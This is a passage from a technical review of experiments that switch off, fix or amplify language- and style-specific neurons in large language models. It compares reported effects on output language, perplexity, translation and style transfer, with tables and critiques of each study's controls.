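The damage was much less specific than the perplexity grid suggests, though. All 30 scores in the other languages also fell. The average loss was 1.39 points in the language whose neurons were off and 0.63 points elsewhere. Switching off Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as far as switching off French neurons did (2.50), and a gap of 0.07 is well within the noise. Switching off Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores by about a point each, slightly more than it lowered the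 Vietnamese score. The two tests may differ because errors accumulate as the model continues its own text.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. Tang and colleagues describe it only as random selection, which would put just over 1% of the selected neurons in each layer of this model, whereas 17% of the Chinese neurons are in the second layer. Some of the damage could therefore come from disturbing an early layer, regardless of which neurons are switched off there.

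One published example shows what went wrong with the answers, which the scores don't. Asked in Simplified Chinese to imagine standing on the summit of Everest, the intact model answered in Simplified Chinese. With the Chinese neurons off, it began in Traditional characters, repeated its first sentence in English, then returned to Traditional characters. It also wrote "my" and "ma" in place of two characters in the mountain's Chinese name. The answer still made sense, describing a climber who had reached the top and felt excited. The model could still answer the question, but it had trouble keeping to one language and script.

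### Why multiple-choice tests showed so little damage

Zeroing LAPE's neurons hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy in Le and Li's experiments, which seems to contradict these results. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) sets the two findings against each other, and points out that LAPE's neurons score close to zero on a measure named LangSpec-F1. Le and Li built this measure from two ratios. If $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy in the target language and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest drop in any other language, then

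$$\text{precision}=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\Delta_{\text{other}}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\Delta}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Switching off the Chinese neurons that LAPE identified lowered Chinese accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and did not lower accuracy in the other two languages. Precision was therefore perfect, but the effect on Chinese was so weak that recall was under 2% and the score was 0.03.

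A model could pick the right option even if it writes poorly in the same language, as the Everest example suggests. The two results are compatible if LAPE's neurons matter mainly for producing text, although the experiments also used models of very different sizes.

### Layer by layer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, reported a far larger loss. Their "neurons" are rows and columns of any weight matrix, including those in attention. They counted a neuron as French, for example, if zeroing it changed its layer's output by more than a threshold on every document in a French corpus. In Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, switching off about 0.13% of the neurons, selected this way, lowered the average score for summaries in four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, where the score measures overlap with a reference summary. Switching off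 the same number of random neurons gave a score of 26.7. In Mistral 7B, switching off the selected neurons lowered the average from 25.8 to 0.21.

This selection method doesn't test whether a "French" neuron is just as important in English. To see what neurons in different layers did, Zhao and colleagues divided Vicuna's 32 layers into the first 8, the middle 22 and the last 2. These groups match the three stages described earlier, except that the middle stage is supposed to work in English. The table shows what happened when they switched off neurons in one part of Vicuna at a time.

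| Test | Neurons switched off | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | None | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| | Random, first layers | 57.8 | 53.9 |
| | Language, first layers | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| | Language, middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| | Language, last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic problems | None | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| | Random, middle layers | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| | Language, middle layers | 7.2 | 3.4 |
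| | Language, first and last layers | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| Common-sense questions | None | 57.8 | 39.5 |
| | Random, middle feed-forward blocks | 57.5 | 39.5 |
| | Language, middle feed-forward blocks | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| | Language, middle attention | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| Summaries | None | 13.1 | 26.6 |
| | Random, last layers | 13.2 | 26.8 |
| | Language, last layers | 13.1 | 25.7 |

The first layers give the best evidence of specificity. Switching off neurons there lowered reading comprehension scores by about 8 points in other languages and by 1 point in English. But Zhao and colleagues chose how many layers to include by finding the number that did the most harm to Chinese and the least to English on this same test. Chinese scores fell by 0.4 points with 6 layers and by 10.6 with 8. German and Spanish scores, which were not used to make that choice, fell by 9.6 and 3.2 points, so the effect is probably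 real but uneven.

In the middle layers, the neurons are not specific to one language. Switching off the "Spanish" ones lowered reading comprehension scores from about 56 to 28.6 in Spanish and from 57.5 to 29.5 in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model solves tasks in English, whatever the language of the question. But the scores would also fall this way if the selection method had picked neurons that the model needs for every text.

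They have some evidence against this second explanation. Only 0.02% of Mistral's neurons were on the list for every language, and leaving these on made little difference on the arithmetic problems, where accuracy outside English was 18.7 instead of 18.3. The intact model scored 26.3. However, that check left the middle layers' attention neurons on, and switching those off did the most harm to English on the common-sense questions. Switching off the language neurons in the middle feed-forward blocks lowered scores in other languages by only 2 points.

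Switching off random neurons sometimes lowered scores too. In Mistral, switching off random neurons in the middle layers lowered the English arithmetic score from 46.0 to 39.2, and switching off language neurons there lowered it to 38.2. The difference was larger in other languages, where the score fell from 26.3 to 24.0 with random neurons off and to 18.4 with language neurons off.

Switching off the language neurons in the last layers had little effect on summaries, although the model failed almost completely at summarising when all the language neurons were off. That failure must therefore come largely from switching off the earlier layers' neurons or from the combination of earlier and last layers. Zhao and colleagues did not report English summaries for the run with all the language neurons off, so it is unclear whether the model lost the ability to write in four languages or to write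 at all.

### Falling back on another language

English has been hard to switch off. Gurgurov and colleagues found that setting the activations of the neurons identified by LAPE to zero had too little effect, so they fixed them at −1 in Llama 3.1 and at −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where even −2 was not enough.

In one experiment, each model answered 70 questions in English as the neurons for more and more languages were disabled. With only the English neurons disabled, Llama 3.1 answered in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. Once French was disabled too, the answers that changed were mostly in Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Disabling Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well led to more Russian, Arabic and Chinese. After German, Russian and Arabic were also disabled, the model switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted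 throughout. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

Gurgurov and colleagues interpret this as an internal "fallback" mechanism. A dedicated mechanism may not be necessary, though, because the ordinary choice of the next token would have the same result. Suppose "the" scores 3, the Spanish "el" 1.5 and the French "le" 1. If the intervention lowers the score of "the" by 2.5, "el" becomes the most likely token. Once the model has written "el", the next word is more likely to be Spanish too. If the intervention also lowers the score of "el" below 1, "le" becomes the most likely token instead.

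The values −1 and −2.5 also change what the experiment can prove. As Gurgurov and colleagues describe it, these values are applied to the first factor of the gated product, the output of Swish, which never goes below about −0.28. A setting of −1 therefore puts the neuron at a level it cannot reach on any text, instead of switching it off, and adds its output vector to the residual stream with a weight that the intact model would never give it in this way. The change of language shows that these neurons can push the model away from English, but not that the model normally depends on them to write English. The failure at zero suggests that it mostly doesn't.

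### Neurons that move text between languages

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, selected neurons by the direction in which they push the residual stream. Like Tang and colleagues, they found that the vectors for translations of the same sentence are most alike in the middle layers. For each layer, they averaged the vectors to find a centre $C$ for each language, and a shared centre for that language and English. A neuron's score is the average amount by which its contribution alone brings the vector $h$ closer to the chosen centre:

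$$\text{score}_i=\text{mean}\big[\cos(h+a_i v_i,\,C)-\cos(h,\,C)\big]$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. Inbound neurons (Type 1 in the paper) are in layers 1 to 20 and move the vector towards the shared centre. Outbound neurons (Type 2) are in layers 21 to 32 and move it towards the centre of one language. Tezuka and Inoue set the top 1,000 neurons of one type to zero, about 0.2% of all neurons, and compared the results with those from zeroing 1,000 random neurons in the same layers.

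With its inbound neurons switched off, Llama 3 8B got much worse at answering short factual questions. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and to 0.23 in Dutch, but only to 0.58 in Korean. Switching off random neurons instead lowered the score by at most 0.04. On a harder exam in Japanese, Korean and French, the model scored exactly zero in every subject, down from overall scores of 0.20 to 0.27. Even guessing should get some answers right, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

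The two researchers also had three models write longer texts, and judged 50 per language themselves. They are not proficient in Dutch, Korean or Italian and relied on machine translation for these, so their fluency judgments are rough. The table shows their judgments alongside the cosine similarity between a language's average vector before and after the intervention, which indicates how much the intervention disturbed the model. This similarity is for layer 20 for inbound neurons and the last layer for outbound ones.

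| Model | Neurons switched off | Similarity to the intact model | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Inbound | −0.15 to 0.06 | Gibberish |
| | Outbound | 0.34 to 0.54 | Often gibberish, sometimes a coherent answer in another language |
| Mistral 7B | Inbound | 0.83 to 0.88 | Less fluent, with much repetition in Italian |
| | Outbound | 0.75 to 0.90 | Less fluent, occasionally in another language |
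| Aya Expanse 8B | Inbound | 0.89 to 0.95 | Mostly coherent, with less variety |
| | Outbound | 0.70 to 0.77 | Repetitive, sometimes in another language or a mixture |

Zeroing the same number of neurons disturbed Llama 3 much more than the other two models, which would explain why only Llama 3 collapsed. In Llama 3, zeroing one language's inbound neurons disturbed text in other languages about as much as text in that language, so the gibberish is not evidence that these neurons are specific to one language. The outbound neurons were more selective. For Japanese text, similarity fell to 0.39 without the Japanese outbound neurons, but only to 0.52 without the Korean ones and to between 0.74 and 0.78 without the Italian or Dutch ones.

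When the outbound neurons were switched off, some answers changed language but remained sensible. Llama 3 was asked in Japanese for an email apologising to a manager about a missed deadline, and wrote it in English. Aya Expanse answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese, and a Korean question about overpopulation in a mixture of Korean and Japanese.

### What one can infer from a loss

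If a model writes gibberish in Japanese after some of its neurons are switched off, that is weak evidence that those neurons were specific to Japanese. Predicting words, following syntax and staying on topic depend on each other, and *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) argues that disrupting a few critical neurons can therefore make all of them fail together. A sensible English email in reply to a Japanese request is much better evidence. To produce it, the model must still be able to interpret Japanese, work out what the email should contain and write correct English, so general damage is unlikely to explain the switch to English.

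Even then, the neurons may only influence which language the model writes in, without storing Japanese vocabulary or grammar. In the two-token example, switching off the French neuron makes "the" more likely than "le", but "le" is still in the model's vocabulary, and the model may still be able to use it correctly.

Perplexity on Chinese text can also rise when the model's command of Chinese is intact. An intervention might move probability from Chinese words to English ones while leaving the relative probabilities of the Chinese words unchanged. If every correct Chinese token kept 29% of its former probability, log-perplexity would rise by 1.24 nats per token, the same increase that followed from changing the neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese. Comparing probabilities among Chinese tokens only would show whether the model had lost its command of Chinese or had just become less likely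 to write it. If the right token still beats the wrong ones by the same margin, its command of Chinese is intact.

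## Can turning neurons up change the language a model writes in?

When a language's neurons are switched off, a model sometimes gives a sensible answer in another language, so the neurons seem to influence which language it writes in. Amplifying them tests whether turning them up is enough to make the model write in that language.

The unprompted writing test that Kojima and colleagues used to compare their top and bottom neurons is also a simple test of whether neurons can change the language a model writes in. Each model wrote 100 texts by random sampling, first unaltered and then with all 2,000 selected neurons fixed at their median values for one language. The table shows the percentage of texts that FastText classified as that language before and after the change.

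| Language | XGLM 564M | BLOOM 1.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 → 89 | 37 → 88 | 83 → 89 |
| German | 0 → 95 | 0 → 86 | 0 → 23 |
| French | 0 → 90 | 13 → 98 | 2 → 7 |
| Spanish | 2 → 78 | 18 → 97 | 1 → 35 |
| Chinese | 7 → 79 | 6 → 90 | 0 → 50 |
| Japanese | 7 → 99 | 0 → 97 | 1 → 10 |
| Average | 9.3 → 88.3 | 12.3 → 92.7 | 14.5 → 35.7 |

The method worked much less well in Llama 2. About 90% of that model's training data was English, and each of the other five languages made up 0.1% or 0.2%, which may have made it harder to steer the model away from English. The intervention also changed a smaller share of Llama 2's neurons. By Kojima and colleagues' way of counting, 2,000 neurons are 0.9% of the small XGLM model but 0.15% of Llama 2. Changing more neurons helps up to a point, after which the text breaks down.

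BLOOM wrote German and Japanese although its developers had not deliberately included either language in the training data. Kojima and colleagues suspect that some text in these languages got in by accident, for example in documents that contain an English text and its translation.

Some of the text was poor. With its Spanish neurons fixed, XGLM listed South American countries, naming Colombia and Paraguay three times each. Its French example was mostly grammatical but made little sense. XGLM is a small model, though, and the text it writes without a prompt may not be much better when its neurons are left alone.

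### Translating into an unnamed language

A translation task can show whether the text has the right content as well as the right language. Kojima and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one, and also tried prompts that did name it. These are the results for German in Llama 2 7B, on 100 sentences:

| Prompt | Neurons fixed | Output in German (%) | BLEU |
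|---|---|---|---|
| Language not named | None | 0 | 2.6 |
| Language not named | German | 66 | 17.7 |
| German named | None | 96 | 32.8 |
| German named | German | 99 | 24.4 |

When the prompt left the language open, holding the German neurons at fixed values produced German in two thirds of cases, and much of it was real translation. The smaller models switched language without translating. XGLM wrote German 38% of the time with a BLEU score of zero, often producing just the word "Deutsch". BLOOM wrote German 56% of the time, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3 because it wrote unrelated text or repeated the English sentence.

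The loss of quality is clearest with the prompt that names German, because the intact model already wrote German in 96% of cases and the intervention could hardly improve the choice of language. BLEU fell by about a quarter. It also fell in Japanese, from 24.3 to 19.7. One likely reason is that the fixed neurons no longer vary from word to word, although some of the drop may only reflect different wording. Without a comparable run on random neurons, it is unclear whether German neurons are especially sensitive or whether any intervention of this size would lower BLEU as much.

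When the prompt explicitly asked for one language, fixing another language's neurons usually did not change the output language. For example, when the prompt asked for German, fixing the French neurons produced French in only 3% of cases. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates its neurons, which offsets the intervention. Chinese was the exception, as fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 96% of cases when the prompt asked for Japanese, perhaps because Llama 2's Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap more than those of other language pairs.

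### Keeping to the language of the question

Models trained mainly on English often answer in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by raising the neurons for the question's language to their average activation in that language. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, as it had in their deactivation experiment.

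| Language | Answers in the right language (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87 → 99 | 4.30 → 4.57 |
| French | 73 → 90 | 4.19 → 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81 → 93 | 3.51 → 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60 → 97 | 3.70 → 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40 → 99 | 4.16 → 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79 → 100 | 2.86 → 2.91 |

The effect on language is large, especially in Indonesian, but most changes in quality are too small to interpret. The Vietnamese quality score fell by 0.13 and the other five rose, though only the Spanish gain of 0.51 is clearly larger than the shifts of up to 0.26 caused by switching off random neurons in the same model.

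Oddly, the Indonesian score hardly changed when more than half of the answers switched language. GPT-4's scores may have depended little on the language of an answer, or the new Indonesian answers may have been otherwise worse than the ones they replaced, cancelling the benefit of being in the right language.

Tang and colleagues also made a model answer a Spanish question about time management in Chinese by switching off the Spanish neurons and turning up the Chinese ones. The answer is a coherent list of tips, although it begins with the English word "Time". This single example shows only that it is possible to change the output language this way.

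### Chat models that already know which language to use

Most people use models trained to follow instructions, and many tell them which language to use. *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Kojima and colleagues' method under these conditions. Four such models answered questions and summarised news in six languages, for 48 combinations of model, task and language.

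Xie and colleagues report that wrong-language output fell by 0.83% on average. The 48 changes they list average a drop of about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese, where wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% and wrong-language summaries from 85% to 46%. Without those two results, the average drop is 0.8 points. Wrong-language output rose in some cases, such as from 18% to 31% in Chinese summaries by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

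To find out why the method so often failed, Xie and colleagues looked at how the model ranked possible next tokens. Fixing the Japanese neurons usually moved Japanese tokens up the ranking, but often not to first place. Because they had set the model to always write the most likely token, those smaller shifts didn't change the text. In the two-token example, raising the probability of "le" from 0.05 to 0.45 would have no effect, since "the" would still be more likely. They suggest that a different decoding method might let the shift affect the text more often.

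The intervention also changed the content of the answers. Xie and colleagues scored how close each Japanese answer was in meaning to a reference answer, with and without the intervention. In Llama 3 8B, the language changed in only 16% of answers, but the content score rose in 19% and fell in 18%. The neurons therefore affect more than the choice of language, at least when 2,000 of them are fixed at once.

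### Adding to activations instead of replacing them

Gurgurov and colleagues compared the replacement used in these experiments with their own method, which adds to activations and which they call language arithmetic.

They translated six simple questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Where are you from?", into 21 languages. For each pair of languages, they asked the questions in one and tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in the other without instructing it to. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language when they used the neurons with the lowest 5% of LAPE scores.

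| Method | Target language's neurons raised | Source language's neurons also switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Add | 43.3 | 55.4 |

Switching off the source language's neurons improved results by 10 to 12 points with either method, and adding beat replacing by a similar margin. A method based on steering directions came in between, at 51.2%. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that a simple direction in the residual stream did better than more complex methods on a later benchmark, CLaS-Bench.

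Adding may work better than replacing because it preserves more of the context, as Gurgurov and colleagues argue, but it may also simply be a stronger intervention. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 in Japanese text and an activation of 0 while the model reads a German question. Either method sets it to 2. Once the model has started writing Japanese, the neuron's activation would be about 2 without intervention, so replacing leaves it at 2 but adding raises it to about 4. The extra activation could help keep the model in Japanese, but could also do more damage in a longer text.

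These questions are a poor test for such damage because a model can answer them with stock phrases. When asked in German how it was, Llama 3.1 replied in Japanese that it was fine today, and when asked in French for its name, it gave a common Korean name in Korean. Gurgurov and colleagues say that the fluency of the forced answers needs more rigorous evaluation, especially in languages with little training data. Like Tang and colleagues, they also used a setting that penalises repetition, which may have hidden repetition as one of the usual signs of damage.

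Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easiest languages to force a model to write in, while results were inconsistent for languages that were probably rarer in the training data.

### A score that counts any shift

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report much higher success rates, averaging over 90%, but they measured something different. They used incomplete sentences such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compared the probability of the right answer in the sentence's own language with the probability of the same answer in the target language:

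$$\delta=\log p(\text{answer in target language})-\log p(\text{answer in source language})$$

Their Language Steering Shift score is the share of sentences for which the intervention raises $\delta$ by any amount. Suppose the intervention lowers the probability of the English "Ireland" from 0.90 to 0.89 and raises that of its Chinese equivalent from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The sentence counts as a success, although "Ireland" is still more than 4,000 times as likely. If the same happened on every sentence, the score would be 100% and the model would continue to write English.

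One of their own tests shows the problem. They started with Indonesian sentences and set the English neurons to zero, which should push the model away from English if it has any effect. Yet the score for steering *towards* English was 84% in Qwen2.5, 100% in Gemma2 and 99% in SeaLLMs-v3.

A likely explanation is that setting the neurons to zero raised their activations slightly, since an English neuron that is inactive on Indonesian text may have a small negative activation. When Rahmanisa and colleagues instead set the neurons to a low value, the 10th percentile of their activations, the scores fell to 34%, 10% and 5%. The score may therefore correctly identify the direction of a push without measuring its strength.

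It is still useful for comparing methods. Fixing each neuron at a level taken from text in the target language, either its median or its highest average for any sentence, gave mean scores of 91% and 92%. Using the neuron's highest activation in the current sentence worked less well. For Tamil, it scored only 1% in Qwen2.5, presumably because a Tamil neuron has no high activation to copy when the sentence is in Indonesian. Steering from Indonesian to the closely related Malay was hard in most models, where even the best methods scored around 50%.

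In Gemma2 2B, Rahmanisa and colleagues also amplified one layer at a time. Layer 19 of 26 gave the highest average score and layer 10 the lowest, and scores in the middle layers were often near zero. This fits the finding that language neurons are scarce in the middle of many models.

### Tasks in the amplified language and in others

If amplifying a language's neurons only changed which language the model writes in, it should do little harm to the model's work in that language. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions: Include-lite (regional knowledge), XWinograd (what an ambiguous pronoun refers to), and XCOPA (the likely cause or effect of an event). They fixed each neuron's activation at the highest average it reached on any sentence in its language. In each cell, the first number is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions in the amplified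 language, and the second is the change on questions in other languages.

| Model | Include-lite | XWinograd | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | +0.38 / −0.11 | +1.27 / −6.71 | −0.44 / −5.49 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | +1.02 / +0.54 | −0.76 / −6.83 | −0.18 / −3.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.26 / −0.17 | −0.03 / −7.19 | −0.22 / −5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.16 / −0.36 | +0.17 / −3.38 | −0.04 / −1.69 |
| Gemma2 9B | +0.87 / −0.77 | +0.29 / −5.46 | +0.13 / −2.24 |
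| Gemma2 2B | +0.25 / −1.03 | +0.15 / −3.38 | +0.07 / −1.43 |

Amplifying French neurons changes little on a French question, probably because many of them are already active. On a Chinese question, it puts them in a state that rarely occurs in Chinese text, and accuracy drops in every model on two of the three tests. Amplifying English neurons is especially harmful on XWinograd, where it reduces accuracy in all the models. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest these neurons may play a part in reasoning.

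The perplexity results follow the same pattern. Amplifying a language's neurons usually made text in that language slightly more predictable for the model and text in other languages less predictable. It did not always help with related languages. Amplifying Malay neurons did not lower perplexity on Indonesian text, nor did amplifying Indonesian neurons lower it on Malay text, although amplifying French neurons could lower it on English text.

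These perplexities were measured on existing text, so a lower value doesn't prove that the model's own writing became more fluent. As with deactivation, a change may reflect only how much probability the model gives to a language.

Translation gives a better idea of what the model writes. The next table shows BLEU scores for English-to-French translation with and without the French neurons amplified, and with and without the word "French" in the prompt.

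| Model | Neither | Neurons amplified | French named | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 0.8 | 9.1 | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | 1.4 | 19.8 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |

In Qwen2.5 and the smaller SeaLLMs model, amplifying the neurons worked about as well as naming the language in the prompt, but in Gemma2 it was a poor substitute. When the prompt already named French, amplification brought no real benefit and lowered Gemma2 9B's score by about 4 points. Across all the languages and models that Rahmanisa and colleagues list, doing both scored lower than naming the language alone in 66 of 96 cases, though many of the losses were under half a point.

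Most of the losses are smaller than the 8.4 points Llama 2 lost in Kojima and colleagues' German test. The models, selectors and languages all differ, so it is hard to say why.

### Does amplification carry skills from one language to another?

Cross-lingual transfer means that a skill learned in one language, usually English, also works in another. Mondal and colleagues argued in 2025 that language neurons do not help with this. As Gurgurov and colleagues describe that work, replacing the neurons' activations or training the neurons further brought little improvement on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, or on XQuAD, a question-answering test.

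Gurgurov and colleagues found otherwise in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo. Amplifying a language's neurons brought modest gains or no change for most pairs of languages, and worked best when the amplified language was the one the task used or a close relative. For example, amplifying Romance or Germanic neurons consistently helped other languages of the same family. They attribute the difference to testing a more varied set of languages, adding to activations instead of replacing them, and not training the models on any of the tasks.

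The gains were more consistent in translation and question answering than in XNLI and multiple-choice reading comprehension, where results were mixed and amplifying a distant language sometimes hurt performance. Translation and question answering require the model to write in a particular language, so some of the gain may come from staying in the right language rather than from transferring a skill. Also, if the model hasn't been trained on a task in English, a better score in Spanish doesn't show whether a newly learned skill has moved between languages.

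Rahmanisa and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. They found gains of up to 10% when they amplified the task's own language, including for some languages with little training data, which is more encouraging than Mondal and colleagues' findings. But amplifying a different language usually reduced accuracy, so they largely agree with Mondal and colleagues on cross-lingual transfer.

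Other neurons may be better candidates. Tezuka and Inoue argue that transfer depends on the neurons that move the residual stream between languages. Most of their inbound neurons are not specific to one language, so LAPE would tend to exclude them. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also uses neurons that languages share, in this case to choose a third language as a bridge between two others. Both proposals are consistent with Mondal and colleagues, since neurons chosen for responding to a single language are unlikely to hold much of what languages have in common.

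### Changing the default language

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make Llama 3 8B default to Hindi or Spanish when the prompt gives little indication of which language to use. They measured this by the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens over the first three generation steps, which largely decide the language of the rest of the text.

Their method, Neural FOXP2, does not change single neurons, although they use the term "language neurons". They consider single neurons unreliable targets because so many are polysemantic. Instead, they work with features that sparse autoencoders find in the residual stream, and proceed in three steps:

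1. They compare each feature's activation on Hindi and English versions of the same prompts, nudge it to see whether Hindi tokens become more likely, and keep the features that do well on both tests.
2. They find the main directions in which these features differ between the two languages, and choose a band of early to middle layers where the directions are strong and stable.
3. While the model writes, they push the features towards Hindi in those layers and subtract the part that pulls towards English.

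The default scores in the table combine the difference in token probability with a language classifier's verdict.

| Intervention | Hindi minus English probability | Default score, Hindi | Default score, Spanish | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Prompt asks for the language | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Same number of random features | −0.49 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
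| Neural FOXP2 | +0.30 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.01 |

The random features had little effect, which is good evidence that the chosen ones matter. The comparison with prompting is less convincing. In Kojima and colleagues' translation test, Llama 2 wrote in German or Japanese at least 96% of the time when explicitly asked to, so the prompting score of 0.38 probably understates what a well-designed prompt can achieve. The results also have no figures for neurons chosen by LAPE, so they can't show whether features work better than single neurons.

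The paper's abstract reports better performance in translation, question answering and other tasks, but the average task score in the main results fell by 0.01. Saha and colleagues stress that making a language the default is not the same as making the model proficient in it, and that a model can produce Hindi tokens with poor grammar. By default, they measured only the first eight tokens of a text, too few to show whether the Hindi stayed fluent.

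## Can changing neurons alter writing style?

Style is harder to measure than language. A program can usually tell French from Japanese by the script or a few common words, but formal and informal English share an alphabet, a grammar and most of their vocabulary, and a rude request may differ from a polite one only by the word "please". Researchers therefore have to rely on classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the classifiers' mistakes end up in the results.

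Neurons for different styles are also harder to separate. When Lai and colleagues applied LAPE to pairs of English styles, nearly 95% of the neurons it selected overlapped between "democratic" and "republican" political writing. LAPE probably contributes to this overlap because it always keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, however high that entropy is. For example, a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in one style and 52% in the other has an entropy of 0.691 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two styles. LAPE will still select this neuron if few others separate the styles better, and will assign it to both styles if both rates exceed its threshold.

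### Rewriting sentences with style neurons off

Lai and colleagues' own method deletes the shared neurons, as described earlier. They tested it by asking Llama 3 8B to rewrite sentences in another style while keeping the meaning. The six pairs of styles were formal and informal, polite and impolite, toxic and neutral, democratic and republican, Shakespearean and modern, and positive and negative. In each run they set the source style's neurons to zero. For example, the "informal" neurons were off when the model had to make an informal sentence formal. They used a classifier to judge the style of the output and measured its fluency by its perplexity under an older model, GPT-2.

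The unaltered model was much better at changing style in some directions than in others. It made 79.5% of impolite sentences polite but only 14.8% of polite sentences impolite, and 34% of its outputs in the second direction were exact copies of the input. Lai and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too little impolite text and that chat models tend towards safe answers.

For formality and politeness, they compared four conditions. Each cell gives style accuracy in percent, then perplexity.

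| Neurons set to zero | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00 / 92.53 | 11.20 / 87.69 | 79.50 / 105.35 | 14.80 / 92.34 |
| Source style | 80.53 / 104.17 | 13.63 / 96.83 | 80.06 / 127.26 | 19.37 / 105.12 |
| Target style | 76.25 / 113.14 | 8.51 / 106.23 | 65.50 / 136.10 | 9.27 / 112.51 |
| Both | 78.42 / 108.22 | 9.27 / 100.79 | 73.48 / 131.22 | 10.36 / 108.64 |

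Zeroing the source-style neurons raised accuracy in all four directions, but only the polite-to-impolite gain, about 91 of the 2,000 test sentences, is clearly more than noise. The informal-to-formal gain amounted to fewer than three sentences out of 500, yet perplexity rose by 13%, almost as much as in the polite-to-impolite direction. In a separate test on toxicity and authorship, zeroing the source-style neurons raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.0 points.

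The best evidence that the neurons affect style comes from comparing the two politeness sets. They contain the same number of neurons, because both lists start at the same length and lose the same shared entries. With the polite neurons off, the model got 4.6 points better at making text impolite and 14 points worse at making it polite. With the impolite neurons off, it got 5.5 points worse at making text impolite and did about as well as before at making it polite. General damage would be unlikely to help in one direction and hurt in the other, depending on which set was off.

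### Why did the text become less fluent?

Lai and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to word choice. When one style's neurons are switched off, words typical of the other style become more probable throughout the sentence, and the model uses them whether or not they fit together.

Strings of target-style words may explain part of the rise in perplexity, but the four conditions suggest they don't explain all of it. If they were the main problem, perplexity should rise most where the style changes most. But when source-style neurons were zeroed, perplexity rose most (21%) from impolite to polite, where accuracy hardly changed. It also rose by 15% to 25% when both sets of neurons were off and neither style had an obvious advantage. Lai and colleagues did not count the target-style words in the outputs, which would have been a more direct test.

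Zeroing both sets of neurons raised perplexity less in every direction than zeroing the target-style set alone, even though it switched off twice as many neurons. The damage therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of neurons zeroed. Upsetting the balance between the styles may itself do some harm, as the explanation predicts.

Another likely factor is how active the neurons are. Lai and colleagues rank neurons by activation, so zeroing the top ones removes large contributions from the residual stream. When they zeroed the source-style neurons chosen by LAPE, which ignores the size of activations, perplexity rose by only 2% to 3% in the same four directions. Those neurons were also less useful for changing style. Some of the rise in perplexity may not reflect a loss of fluency, since GPT-2 may assign a rude sentence higher perplexity than a polite one even when both are well written.

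Zeroing the same number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, would show how much of the damage is specific to style neurons. Lai and colleagues did not include this control in the main experiments or the appendices. The contrast between the polite and impolite sets partly makes up for its absence for style accuracy, but not for fluency, so zeroing any set of highly active neurons might raise perplexity similarly. They also report no repeated runs or error bars, so the gains of about half a point can't be distinguished from chance.

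The appendices repeat the main comparison on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but only for the complete method, which adds contrastive decoding to restore fluency. Even with contrastive decoding, some published examples have problems that a style classifier would not detect. Asked for a polite version of "It's hot, open the window", the steered model wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?", which changes who opens it. It turned a complaint about a dry slice of food into "The slice was moist and taste good."

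### Removing the shared neurons

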